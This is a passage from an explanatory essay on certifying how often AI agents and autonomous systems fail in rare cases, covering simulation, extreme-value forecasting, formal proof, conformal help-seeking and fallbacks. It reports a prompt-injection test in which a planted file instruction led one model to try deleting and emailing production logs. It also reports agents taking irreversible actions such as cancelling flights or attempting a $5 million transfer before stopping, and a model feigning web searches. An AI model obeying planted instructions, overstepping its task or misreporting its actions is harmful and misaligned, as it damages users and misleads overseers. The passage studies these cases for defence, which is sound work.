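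Simulation can give an estimate of a rare failure's probability that is millions of times too low. In *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability*, Helal and Elvira (2025) tested several methods on a system that fails when the sum of 80 random inputs exceeds a limit. The true probability was 2.3 in 10,000. One version of subset simulation, which used a single sampling distribution, estimated 5.6 in a trillion, about 40 million times too low. Its estimates varied by only about 50%, so an engineer who checked the result by repeating the test would probably have trusted it.

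Helal and Elvira's remedy is to use several sampling distributions and keep them apart. On the same problem, their method gave an estimate of 2.1 in 10,000. In another test, it found all four separate failure regions, while a rival method found two. But with fewer sampling distributions than failure regions, their method too settled on the most probable points, and engineers seldom know how many regions there are. Yang and colleagues also stress that checking the observed weights can't establish that the sampler covers failures it has never produced.

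Dietrich and colleagues' ordinary share is a safer remedy. Their formula gives a bound of about 1 in 580 for the company's test of 10,000 letters. This is well above the true rate, so the certificate is correct despite the hidden flaw. The bound is also more than 300 times the estimate, and this looseness is largely unavoidable because failures outside the suspected region can appear only among the ordinary draws. Ruling out a hidden failure rate of one in a million therefore takes about 3 million ordinary draws, the same number as a plain test.

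An assumption about the shape of the failure region can reduce that number. Arief and colleagues assume that making a case harder never turns a failure into a success. For example, if a car crashes when the vehicle ahead brakes moderately, it must also crash when that vehicle brakes hard. This assumption lets them train a neural network to mark out a region that contains every failure. They then estimate the probability of the whole region, which is an upper bound on the probability of failure. If the network is poor, the region is too large and the bound is loose but still correct.

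That assumption is plausible for a simple braking system but doubtful for a learned driver. Li and colleagues examined eight openly available autopilots and found that most did not behave this consistently. Some passed a difficult test and failed an easier one. When this happens, the neural network can leave real failures outside the region, and the guarantee no longer holds.

### When the simulator is wrong

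All of these bounds describe the simulated system, so DNV makes its certificates conditional on the simulator reflecting the real system well enough. In the cruise-control test, Dietrich and colleagues began with a set of starting speeds and distances from which a car that can brake at 8 metres per second squared should never hit the one ahead. When they changed only the braking, reducing it to 3 metres per second squared, the car crashed from 0.845% of those starting conditions.

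The effect of such errors on a certificate follows from a simple inequality:

real failure rate ≤ simulated failure rate + share of cases that are safe in the simulator but fail in reality.

More computing can reduce the uncertainty in the first term, but only real tests provide evidence about the second. If a carmaker repeats 1,000 randomly chosen simulated cases on a track and finds no such disagreements, the rule of three implies that they could still occur in up to 0.3% of cases. The carmaker then cannot certify a failure rate below 0.3%, even if the simulated car never crashes. Certifying a rate of one in a million would again take 3 million real tests, unless the carmaker can justify an assumption about the simulator's errors in untested cases.

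The usual remedies are to build simulators from recorded data, to repeat selected scenarios on a track, and to put a real car among virtual traffic, as Feng and co-authors did. These methods can expose errors and replace simulated parts with real ones, but they don't usually measure the errors that remain. The carmaker's staff who worked with Song and colleagues rated the importance of simulator credibility at 4.2 out of 5, behind only two questions about how to test cars with a single learned system.

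This problem is smaller for the payment agent, because the copy under test can run the same software as the real agent. Only its surroundings are artificial, including the letters and the replies from banks and suppliers.

### How often does a skilled forgery arrive?

Simulation can measure how an agent handles skilled forgeries, but not how many will arrive. In the example, the company assumed that 1 letter in 10,000 was a skilled forgery, and every weight depended on that figure. But even if none of the thirty letters in the real record was a skilled forgery, the true share could be as high as 9.5%. An agent that accepts 1 in 20 skilled forgeries would then fail on about 1 letter in 210, nearly 1,000 times the estimated rate.

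The same problem affects continuous quantities, such as wind speed or braking force. *Propagation of Input Tail Uncertainty in Rare-Event Estimation* (2024) studies the probability that a sum of random inputs exceeds a high level, when data determine the middle of the input distribution well but not its tail. The estimate is much more sensitive to what the data leave out when the tail is heavy, because a large sum then usually comes from one enormous input that may lie beyond anything on record. With a light tail, a large sum usually comes from many moderately large inputs, and the data contain examples of those.

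For language models, even the list of possible inputs is hard to define. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) turn random numbers into prompts, so every prompt has a definite probability. They use subset simulation to estimate how often a model gives extremely long or repetitive answers. This took as few as 200 runs, and it worked on ten openly available models and on two that they could test only by sending prompts, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. But the probabilities changed substantially with how they generated the prompts, and they warn that the figures are "not estimates of deployment prevalence". They contrast their method with one from OpenAI that uses realistic conversations but loses precision when the behaviour is very rare.

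One remedy is to extend the tail with a fitted curve, but this brings back the difficulties of extrapolating from thirty letters. Another is to state the frequency as an assumption, as Wang and colleagues do with the share of attackers. The certificate would then give a maximum failure rate for the agent that holds if no more than 1 letter in 10,000 is a skilled forgery, and anyone who doubts that figure could substitute another.

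The company could also certify the agent's behaviour on skilled forgeries alone, without estimating how often they occur. With 250 failures among 5,000 forgeries, it can say with 95% confidence that the agent accepts at most about 5.5% of forgeries like these. Thirty real letters could not provide this case-specific guarantee for a kind of forgery they didn't include. However, someone has to think of the forgery first, and the guarantee doesn't give the expected harm per year.

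Of the three problems, only the unknown frequency remains open. More runs can make a missed failure less likely, and more track tests can reveal errors in a simulator, but neither provides evidence about how often a rare case arises. Decades of records can narrow the uncertainty for weather or air traffic. Such records are much less useful for forged letters, because thieves decide how many to send and will send more of any kind that the agent accepts.

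## Can good behaviour in common cases vouch for rare ones?

After three years, the payment company has a record of 30 decisions about merger letters and 2,999,970 about everything else. It wants to use the ordinary decisions as evidence about the rare ones. Employers often reason this way when they expect a clerk who has handled thousands of invoices well to handle an unusual letter well too. The inference can be sound, but it needs a premise that connects the two kinds of case, and the ordinary decisions can't establish that premise.

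### Two carts with the same record

*Certifying Plans under Model Mismatch* proves this for machines that carry out a fixed plan, such as a robot making a short sequence of movements. The engineers have a simulator and a few measurements of how the real machine moved. For each step of the plan, a certifier computes a region guaranteed to contain the real machine. If no region touches an obstacle, the plan is safe.

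Suppose the machine is a cart that the engineers have measured only at speeds of up to 1 metre per second, and that the plan takes it to 3 metres per second at the fifth step. The proof imagines two carts:

1. Both carts move exactly as measured in every situation on record.
2. In a small neighbourhood of the situation that the plan reaches at the fifth step, the first cart goes a distance *a* further left than expected and the second goes *a* further right. The deviation fades out smoothly before it reaches any measured situation.
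3. The carts follow the same path for four steps. After the fifth, they are 2*a* apart.

The data are the same for both carts, so the certifier gives the same answer for both. To be right about both, its region must be at least 2*a* wide. The data don't limit *a*, so no finite region is wide enough for every cart that fits the measurements. The certifier has to decline, return an infinitely wide region, or make an assumption about unmeasured speeds. The proof that coverage can't be guaranteed for every single letter uses a similar pair of worlds.

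The payment agent has the same problem. If no logged letter cited a court order, two agents could agree on all 3,000,000 logged decisions, yet one of them might approve any letter that cites one.

Sometimes even data from the right situations would not help. *Latent Safety Filters* (2026) studies certifiers that work from a compressed summary of a machine's state. It constructs a system in which a quantity missing from the summary steadily increases the danger while the summary stays constant. A safe run and a failing one then have identical summaries, so no certificate computed from the summary can be right about both. A payment log that stores the text of each letter but not the sender's address could hide a fraud in the same way.

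### A limit on how fast the error can change

The remedy in *Certifying Plans under Model Mismatch*, a method named ForeReach, is to assume a limit L on how fast the simulator's error can change from one situation to another:

difference between two errors ≤ L × distance between the two situations.

Mathematicians call L a Lipschitz bound. Suppose the real cart goes 2 cm further per step than the simulator predicts at 1 metre per second, and L is 3 cm for each additional metre per second. At 3 metres per second, the error must lie between −4 and 8 cm. If the engineers also measure an error of 3 cm at 2.5 metres per second, the range narrows to between 1.5 and 4.5 cm. ForeReach combines the ranges from all the measurements and carries the remaining uncertainty forward through the plan. It issues a certificate only if the resulting regions stay clear of every obstacle and within the conditions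 for which someone has declared L.

Smoothness makes the required width finite but doesn't remove it. If *a* is a hidden error that the limits on smoothness still allow, and later steps magnify it by a factor *g*, every correct region must extend at least

*a* × *g* − C × *a*²

to either side at the end of the plan, where C corrects for curvature in the machine's motion. An unstable machine has a large *g*, so it needs more data near the planned path or more room around it.

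The researchers tested ForeReach on two simulated vehicles. Some plans followed a corridor with many measurements, and others entered a region with none. One rival method, global calibration, fits a single error bound to all the measurements and applies it everywhere. On the simpler vehicle, it certified every plan that entered the unmeasured region. None of the areas it computed for these plans contained the vehicle's whole path, and half of the plans hit an obstacle. ForeReach certified none of these plans, but it certified 99.8% of the safe plans in the measured corridor.

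For the second vehicle, a simplified car, the share of unmeasured paths that global calibration contained fell from 42% to 4.5% as the number of measurements in the usual places rose from 25 to 400. The extra data made its regions narrower everywhere, including where they should have been wide. ForeReach used the same measurements to certify 98% of the safe plans in the corridor instead of 49%.

Where measurements are taken also matters more than how many there are. In a test with plans from a learned controller, moving 400 measurements to the regions the plans visited raised the share of safe plans that ForeReach certified from 69.5% to 97.1%.

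However, ForeReach depends on L being correct. Its software checks whether any two measurements contradict the declared limit, and in the cart example, an error of 7 cm at 2.5 metres per second would do so. To see what this check can miss, the researchers used an error that stayed flat at every measured speed but rose steeply at higher ones, and declared a limit that was too small by a factor of 31.7. No pair of measurements contradicted the declared limit, and ForeReach certified a plan that hit an obstacle. Three published methods for estimating the limit from data all returned zero.

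When the researchers added measurement noise, ForeReach rejected the same plan, but only because the noise happened to widen its regions. The check still found no problem, and even after the researchers halved the limit again, it flagged one in only 9 of 140 conditions.

For letters, it's hard to see what a useful limit would be. A genuine letter and a forged one may differ by only one digit in the account number, so the smallest possible change to a letter can completely change the right answer.

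### Forecasting the worst of 100,000 prompts

Instead of assuming smoothness, evaluators can make an assumption about the pattern of near misses. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) do this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* to predict failures in a large deployment from a small test without any failures. They rely on the elicitation probability, the chance that any one answer to a given prompt shows the unwanted behaviour. A prompt that gets only harmless answers in testing may still have an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000.

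They convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score, −ln(−ln *p*), and take the ten highest scores in the test. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that under fairly general conditions these scores lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of how rare they are. They extend this line to predict the scores of rarer prompts.

Suppose the company gives its agent 1,000 forged letters and works out the chance that it approves each one. The tenth most likely to be approved (the top 1%) has a chance of 1 in 100 million, and the most likely (the top 0.1%) has a chance of 1 in 10,000. The number of zeros has halved, from eight to four. If the trend follows a straight line, the number of zeros keeps halving with every tenfold increase in letters, so the worst of 10,000 letters would fool the agent about 1 time in 100, and the worst of 100,000 about 1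 time in 10. The test would thus predict a serious weakness even if the agent approved none of the 1,000 forgeries.

Jones and colleagues tried this on prompts that ask for instructions for making dangerous substances. From tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was off by a factor of about 250. Larger tests gave better forecasts. When the researchers used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. About a third of all the forecasts were too low, meaning they understated the risk.

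Forecasts across a factor of 1,000 are useful to a developer who wants an early warning, but a 50-fold error is large for a certificate. The test prompts also came from the same source as the later ones, so the experiments do not show what happens when users change their behaviour.

Later research has improved the inputs. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) estimates the probabilities of individual rare events and suggests using them as elicitation probabilities. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* reliably forecast the worst case among new prompts from 30% of a set of 7,725 prompts. But the set consisted of 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests, so a random split would give almost every new prompt a paraphrase in the 30%.

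In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) examine rare cases that have no close relatives in the test. They divide the forecast's error into noise from the few highest scores, the curvature of the real tail, and the effect of any rare kind of prompt missing from the test. A missing kind always lowers the forecast. In one experiment, specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of prompts. At that rate, a test of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing none, while a deployment of 891 has a 94% chance of containing at least one. If the test contains none, the straight line used for the forecast describes only the ordinary prompts.

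The forecasts also failed on prompts from real users. For toxic messages in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, Schwarzer and Niekum forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested.

They propose changing the model instead of the forecast, by training it until its worst scores fall on the line. In a game where a model must keep a password secret, this reduced the forecast's squared error about 60-fold and also made leaks far less likely. Without a safeguard, though, the training made the forecast more accurate by making the model worse, and the highest chance of a leak rose from about 11% to over 50%. The method also needs large training sets that contain the rare kinds of prompt, so it can't prepare a model for a kind that nobody has collected.

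OpenAI uses ordinary conversations to forecast how often a new model will misbehave. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with an older model, had a new model write the next reply, and counted how often it misbehaved. Most of the forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the rates seen after release. For GPT-5.4, the largest error was a factor of 21. In 35.2 of every 100,000 conversations, the model used its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web, and the forecast was 1.7. Differences between the test environment and the real one caused most of the largest errors.

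This is good evidence about behaviour that occurs a few times in 100,000 conversations. But a failure that occurs once in 10 million has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million. Williams and colleagues recommend other methods for such failures. Their forecast also holds only for the kinds of conversation they sampled.

### Certificates for a single letter

Another type of certificate needs no record of past cases at all, because it concerns one input. In randomized smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter put into its standard form in 2019, the system classifies many copies of the input with random noise added and returns the most common answer. If that answer comes up with probability at least *p*, no change to the input smaller than

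R = σ × Φ⁻¹(*p*)

can alter it. Here σ is the strength of the noise, and Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the point on a standard bell curve below which a share *p* of the curve lies.

Suppose the payment agent reads scanned letters, with pixel brightness running from 0 to 1. It adds noise of strength 0.5 to 1,000 copies of a letter and gets "genuine" every time. With 99.9% confidence, *p* is then at least 99.3%, and R is 1.23. Distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, so changing 150 pixels by 0.1 each could not alter the answer. The guarantee is as strong for the first letter of its kind as for the millionth, because the company generates all the evidence itself by adding noise to the letter being checked.

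The certificate guarantees a stable answer, which may be wrong. An agent that calls every letter genuine would get the largest possible radius. If a forgery lies within the certified radius of a genuine letter, the agent will give both the same answer and so get one of them wrong.

Smoothing limits how quickly the agent's answers change as a letter changes, and this limit holds because of how the agent works. The argument still needs a premise about the world, namely that letters this close together have the same right answer. That is plausible when the differences come from dust on the scanner, but false when a forger needs to change only a few pixels.

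### Proof over every state

Formal verification replaces sampling with mathematical proof. Engineers model the system and its surroundings, state what must never happen, and prove that it can't happen from any starting point in the model. The proof covers a state that occurs once in a billion years as fully as one that occurs every minute.

Researchers have tried this on ACAS Xu, the unmanned-aircraft version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system. Its original design looks up each manoeuvre in a table of over 2 GB, too large for older aircraft computers. According to *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020), 45 small neural networks can approximate the table in about 3 MB, but the networks had been too complex for anyone to prove that they avoid collisions from every starting position.

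Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, attempted that proof by working backwards from collisions:

1. They rounded the positions, speeds and headings that the networks receive, so that only a finite number of inputs remained.
2. They divided all possible near-collisions into 1,267,200 small sets.
3. For each set, they calculated where the aircraft could have been one second earlier, keeping only the positions from which the networks would have given the command that led there.
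4. They repeated this until no earlier positions remained or the path reached a distance of more than 60,760 feet, where encounters begin.

The rounded system would have been safe if every path had died out, but the search usually found a collision within a minute. The original networks, without rounding, failed in the same encounters. In one, the other aircraft was behind the drone and the drone was already moving out of the way, but the networks turned it back into the other aircraft's path.

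Random simulation rarely finds such failures. Bak and Tran ran 150 million simulated encounters in which the two aircraft were also converging in altitude. About seven ended in a collision, none with the drone flying faster than 343 feet per second. The backward search found a collision at 964 feet per second. From the simulations alone, fast drones would have seemed safe, because their collisions were too rare to turn up in the sample.

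A proof did succeed for drones flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, which is faster than airliners normally cruise. It took 32 minutes and 3.7 million cases. The proof covers only the version with rounded inputs, but engineers could make it apply by installing that version.

Even this proof relies on simplifications. It assumes perfect sensors, a drone that obeys every command instantly, and another aircraft that flies straight at constant speed, and it checks for collisions only once a second. These simplifications make the failures more convincing, since bad sensors or slow responses can't explain them. They also weaken the successful proof, because the pilot of a real aircraft may turn.

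The model's size matters too. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) proved two collision-avoidance systems safe, but both were simplified examples the researchers had built. For driverless cars, He and colleagues consider proof over all scenarios impractical, because the number of scenarios grows exponentially with the number of things that can vary. They prefer to prove that the probability of failure is below a threshold, which again requires knowing how often each scenario occurs.

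### Cheaper proofs of the wrong thing

Cost used to be the main objection to formal proof, and AI is reducing it. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026), a general-purpose coding agent writes complete proofs about programs, which otherwise takes specialists a lot of time. *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (2026) reports that another agent, Aleph, proved 94% of the goals in a benchmark drawn from compilers and other demanding software, but describes the price of running such agents as prohibitive. A few months later, *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (2026) reported savings of up to 30.9% on problems that both its system and the strongest rival could solve.

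People who rely on these proofs don't have to trust the AI that wrote them, because a small program can check every step, but they do have to trust the statement being proved. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) points out that each proof needs a formal description of the intended behaviour and a model of the program. Nobody can write a formal definition of a genuine merger letter, so a proof can't establish that the agent recognises one.

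*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) shows another limit, which making proofs easier can't remove. If agents can use a sufficiently powerful tool, any method that never certifies a dangerous agent must fail to certify some safe one, even for a single fixed input. The result doesn't make such a method's certificates less reliable, and it doesn't show that anybody would want to build the safe agents the method misses.

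The company could prove something narrower. Suppose ordinary software around the agent blocks any payment to a new account unless the supplier has signed the change with a digital key it registered earlier. Engineers could prove that this software never lets an unsigned change through, whatever the letter looks like and whatever the language model outputs. The proof would cover frauds nobody has invented yet, but not a thief who steals the key or persuades the supplier to sign.

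### Where the assumptions get their support

All of these methods fill the gap in the data with an assumption that further data could refute:

| Method | Assumption | An observation that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| ForeReach | The simulator's error changes no faster than L | Two measurements between which it changes faster |
| Forecasting from extremes | The highest scores continue along a line, and the test lacks no important kind of prompt | Later prompts that score far above the line |
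| Randomized smoothing, as evidence that an answer is right | Inputs within the radius have the same right answer | A genuine letter and a forgery closer together than that |
| Formal proof | The world behaves like the model | An aircraft that turns when the model has it flying straight |

Data can't confirm any of them where there are no observations, for the same reason that the two carts look alike. Support has to come from outside the system's own record and extend to the rare cases themselves.

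Physics can provide it. In the ForeReach test with the simplified car, the simulator's error is zero until sideways acceleration reaches about 8.8 metres per second squared, when the tyres begin to slip. A million gentle turns would therefore show no error. But engineers know from other cars and tyres that the point where slipping begins depends on friction, and they can calculate how quickly the error grows from there. The researchers derived a valid L this way, from the equations rather than the measurements.

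The researchers knew the "real" car's properties exactly because they had written its equations themselves, whereas a manufacturer usually knows its car's properties only within a range. When the researchers computed L for every value within 5% of the design, ForeReach still certified 99.3% of the safe plans in the measured corridor. With a range of 20%, it certified 87.0%. It issued no false certificates in either case for plans that entered the unmeasured region. However, the true values lay within these ranges and the equations had the right form, whereas a friction range measured on dry roads would not support a certificate on ice.

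No law of nature limits how quickly thieves can change the way they forge letters. But the requirement for a signed change has outside support, because it relies on digital signatures being hard to forge, and cryptographers unconnected to the company keep trying to forge them. Their failures so far are better evidence about the next unusual letter than 2,999,970 ordinary payments are.

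## Can a system recognise a rare case and hand it over?

The payment company could avoid certifying how its agent handles merger letters by having the agent pass them to a person. It would then need to certify only the agent's rule for when not to act. The extra work would be small, since there are only ten merger letters a year and the 1,000 cases of other rare kinds come to about four per working day.

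### Copying the clerks where data are thin

One version of this idea comes from reinforcement learning, in which software learns which actions lead to good results. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Luck can mislead software that learns a policy only from old records. If a clerk skipped a security check twice and nothing went wrong, the records contain only good results for skipping it.

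Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, avoid this by falling back on the existing policy:

1. The software counts how often each action occurs in each situation in the log.
2. If the count is below a threshold N, the new policy must choose that action exactly as often as the existing policy does.
3. The new policy gives all the remaining probability to whichever well-recorded action has the best estimated result.

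Suppose clerks phone the supplier about nine merger letters in ten and redirect payments at once for the rest. If both actions fall below the threshold, the new policy does the same, in the same proportions.

The two policies differ only where there are plenty of data, so errors about the rare cases largely cancel when we compare them. With confidence 1 − δ, the new policy's average result is worse than the old one's by at most

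(4V / (1 − γ)) × √((2/N) × ln(2SA × 2^S / δ)) − estimated improvement,

where V is the largest possible total reward, γ is the weight given to each later step relative to the one before, S is the number of situations and A is the number of actions. The formula is very demanding. With ten situations, two actions, γ = 0.9 and 95% confidence, keeping the first term down to a tenth of V requires an N of about 4.4 million. Laroche and colleagues treat N as a setting to tune, large enough for safety but small enough to leave room for improvement.

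The guarantee also holds only on average and relative to the old policy. If the clerks lose money on one merger letter in ten, an agent that copies them will too. Copying also requires access to the existing policy itself. The payment company can't tell from thirty logged letters what a clerk would do with the next one, so the simplest way to copy a clerk is to ask one.

### Treatments seen five times

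*Multi-Objective SPIBB* (Satija, Pineau and colleagues, 2021) shows what can happen without such a rule, using hospital records of 20,954 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The study sorted the patients' conditions into 750 groups and the treatments into 25 combinations of fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure).

A standard learning method recommended treatments that doctors had given to patients in the same condition an average of 5.3 times, compared with 138.2 times for the doctors' most common choices. In 722 of the 750 conditions, doctors usually gave no vasopressors, but the method recommended them in 562 of those conditions, and more than half of these recommendations were for high doses.

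This policy's estimated survival score was 97.7, compared with 64.8 for the doctors, on a scale where 100 means that every patient survives. The high score is more likely to result from sparse data than from better dosing, which would have had to save nearly all of the roughly 14% of patients in the data who died.

Satija and colleagues limited how far a policy could depart from the doctors' choices where data were scarce, and penalised treatments that occurred fewer than ten times. Two of the resulting policies differed from the doctors' choices more than the rest did. They recommended treatments that had been seen 61 and 56 times per condition, and gave vasopressors in only 93 and 134 of the 722 conditions, respectively.

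Deleting rare treatments from the data worked badly. When the researchers removed every treatment with fewer than 100 observations, the standard method's survival score fell to 11.3, compared with 66.0 for the doctors and 86.8 for the researchers' own method. Some rare treatments are apparently worth keeping. But all of these scores are estimates from old records, and no patient received the recommended treatments.

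### Blocking what the logs can't support

The filter of Baheri and Wei has no clerk to copy, so it decides from the logs which of a language model's actions to block. It calculates the risk as follows:

1. Before looking at the logs, engineers fix the number of observations n that each action needs in each situation. The method uses exactly the first n. Otherwise, earlier outcomes could influence how many observations it used, and the margin of error would be wrong.
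2. It works out how often each outcome followed the action. The true probabilities may differ from these shares by a total of up to β = √((2/n) × ln((2^k − 2) × R/δ)), where k is the number of possible outcomes, R is the number of pairs of situation and action, and δ is the permitted chance of a false certificate.
3. It assumes the worst probabilities within that margin, which means moving up to β/2 of the probability to the most dangerous outcomes.
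4. It works backwards from the end of the task. With no steps left, the risk is 1 if irreversible harm has occurred and 0 if it hasn't. With one step left, the risk in each situation is that of the most dangerous permitted action, and so on back to the start.
5. If the risk at the start is too high, it forbids actions one at a time until the risk is acceptable.

The thirty clean redirections involve a single pair of situation and action, with two possible outcomes (the right account or a wrong one). At 95% confidence, β is about 0.5, so the method allows for a 25% chance of a wrong account. This is looser than the earlier bound of 9.5% because β is no smaller when there are no failures. Lowering the bound to 1 in 1,000 would take about 1.8 million clean cases. The filter would therefore block redirections and hand them to a person, and its certificate would cover an agent that never redirects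 payments alone.

The filter allows some unfamiliar actions, because an action whose worst listed outcome is harmless needs no data. In the file-system test, it blocked 4.2% of situation-action pairs. A cruder rule that blocked every pair with fewer than ten observations was just as safe but blocked 80.2%.

Baheri and Wei also tested the filter on a scripted agent and on small language models from the Qwen2.5 family, with 150 tasks in each of seven set-ups. In 39 of every 150 tasks, a file contained a planted instruction to delete the production logs and email them out. Without the filter, the share of tasks that ended in harm ranged from zero to 84.7% across the set-ups. With the filter, none of the 1,050 tasks ended in harm, which puts an upper bound of 0.29% on the average rate of harm.

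The largest model had obeyed the planted instruction in 31 of 39 attacks. The filter blocked every attempted deletion, and the model completed as many tasks as before. A smaller model's completion rate rose from 3.3% to 38.7% because after each block it went back to get the confirmation it had skipped. At one setting, the smallest model completed no tasks but always stopped safely.

These results depend on a few yes-or-no facts capturing everything that matters for the next step. When the researchers removed the fact recording whether the agent had confirmation, a statistical check of the logs found a problem in four of the seven pairs it could test. The check can expose a bad set of facts, but a set that passes may still leave out something that matters.

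The list of possible outcomes is harder to check. "Right account or wrong account" is complete by definition, but other lists can miss a harmful outcome. If the engineers list changing a supplier's phone number as harmless, the filter would permit it, and a thief could then intercept the call that confirms a payment redirection.

### Asking only when unsure

Blocking every redirection sends even the clearest letters to a person. Conformal prediction can reduce these referrals by having a system ask a person only when its prediction set contains more than one answer.

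Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, applied this to robots that plan with a language model. Their system, KnowNo, has the model propose four next steps and adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". Conformal prediction then narrows the five options to a prediction set. If the set has one option, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose.

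If the person always answers correctly and can rely on the robot to carry out every plan, the robot fails only when the right option is missing from the set, so the coverage rate is also a success rate. For tasks with several steps, KnowNo calibrates on whole sequences and scores each sequence by the step with the lowest confidence.

In one test, a robot arm had only partial information about a person's preferences when sorting toy food for them. The target success rate was 75%. The arm succeeded in 74% of 50 trials, compared with 38% without help, but it requested help in 92% of the trials. In another experiment, a weaker language model still met its target for correct plans but requested help more often.

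*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that the guarantee holds only on average and assumes exchangeability. A robot could therefore get every instance of a rare kind of case wrong without asking for help.

Later methods mostly keep these conditions. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) applies conformal prediction to a model that checks a robot's possible actions, and the method needs calibration examples from the same distribution as the robot's later tasks. *INSIGHT* (2025) tests requests for help when objects have moved or are new to the robot, where the formal guarantee no longer applies. In *Conformal Selective Acting*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) aim for a bound that holds at every moment on one organisation's stream of cases, even while its model keeps changing. That would suit the payment company better than an average over many users, but the company's stream still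 contains only ten merger letters a year.

### Noticing too late

A handover also has to come before the harm. A moving vehicle can recover only up to a certain moment, and a system that waits longer can't use its fallback.

*Recoverability, Not Invariance* (2026) presents a certificate that covers a car's cautious recovery mode but not its ordinary driving. A monitor keeps predicting where the car will go in each mode and schedules the switch ahead of time. The researchers tested this on a full-size autonomous racing car in the rain, at up to 20 metres per second. On some corners, the monitor predicted that the car would run wide on the fast line but return to the cautious line in recovery mode. The car's tracking error after every recovery was lower than before any of the switches, and the median fell from 0.38 to 0.04. The approach works because physics makes the next few seconds of a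 car's path predictable.

Language-model agents often notice a reason to stop only after they have acted. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of nearly identical tasks. The agent should do one task in each pair, but a single change in the other gives it a reason to stop or ask. The best model handled both tasks correctly in 59.5% of pairs. On average, the models correctly handled 80.6% of the tasks they should do, but only 59.1% of those they should not.

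Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. Three tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated account didn't hold enough money. In tasks where the reason to stop emerged partway through, 74% of failures came after the agent had received that information.

Stronger models released since the test may do better, but the tested models that were better at the tasks weren't consistently better at stopping. Some newer models stopped correctly more often than their predecessors, and others less often. An agent's own judgement is therefore a weak basis for a handover rule. A filter outside the model, like Baheri and Wei's, can hold back an action until the checks are complete.

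### Unfamiliar cases that look ordinary

Many proposals add a detector that flags unfamiliar inputs. A basic inequality limits how well any such detector can work:

share of the new kind flagged ≤ share of ordinary cases flagged + d.

Here d is the total variation distance, the most that the probability of any set of inputs can differ between the two kinds of case. If the distribution of letters from a new fraud overlaps 90% with that of ordinary letters, d is 0.1. A detector that flags 1% of ordinary letters can then catch at most 11% of the fraudulent ones.

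That limit applies even to a designer who knows exactly what the new fraud looks like. A detector trained only on ordinary letters is limited further, because its training data contain no information about the next kind of fraud and it must let most ordinary letters through. Some possible fraud will always resemble the letters it lets through, so no training method can guarantee a high detection rate for every new kind. Such a detector can still catch kinds that differ clearly from ordinary letters, but thieves try to keep d small.

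A detector can also flag cases that are unfamiliar but harmless. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025) concludes that detecting unfamiliar inputs is not enough on its own to assure safety. It proposes predicting the system's path over a short period and raising an alarm if the path would break a safety rule. This checks for danger directly, but the prediction comes from a learned model, which may be wrong in the same unfamiliar conditions.

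Certifying a detector on real cases takes as many cases as certifying a decision, so showing with 95% confidence that it misses at most 1 merger letter in 100 would again take 30 years. Testing with staged letters would be much faster, and the right answer is easier to establish for a detector because deciding whether a letter mentions a merger is simpler than deciding whether it is genuine.

The company can avoid the problem by using ordinary software to send every attempt to change a supplier's bank account to a person, however normal the request looks. If the log contains 12,000 such changes over three years, people will receive 4,000 requests a year instead of ten, or 16 per working day. They will then see every merger letter that would change an account, even if the agent fails to recognise it.

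### Fallbacks have rare cases too

The safety of handing over a case depends on what the system does while it waits. Baheri and Wei assume that stopping never causes harm. If stopping caused harm with probability h, their method could not certify a risk below h, however many other actions the filter forbade, because the filter always permits stopping and they calculate risk as if the system takes the most dangerous permitted action.

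On 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors. The car also hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Pulling over is a sensible fallback after most minor collisions because it clears the lane, but in this rare case the car should have stayed where it was.

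Staying put isn't always safe either, since a stationary car can block traffic or an ambulance. A payment is easier to hold back. The company can usually keep paying the old account, or pay nothing for a few days, without irreversible harm. The delay can cause problems, for example if the old account has closed and the supplier stops deliveries, but a person normally has time to respond.

### When everyone asks at once

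On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog.

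According to Waymo's (2026) filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, some traffic signals were dark by noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above normal and answers slowed. Some cars waited at intersections for a reply, and the company suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

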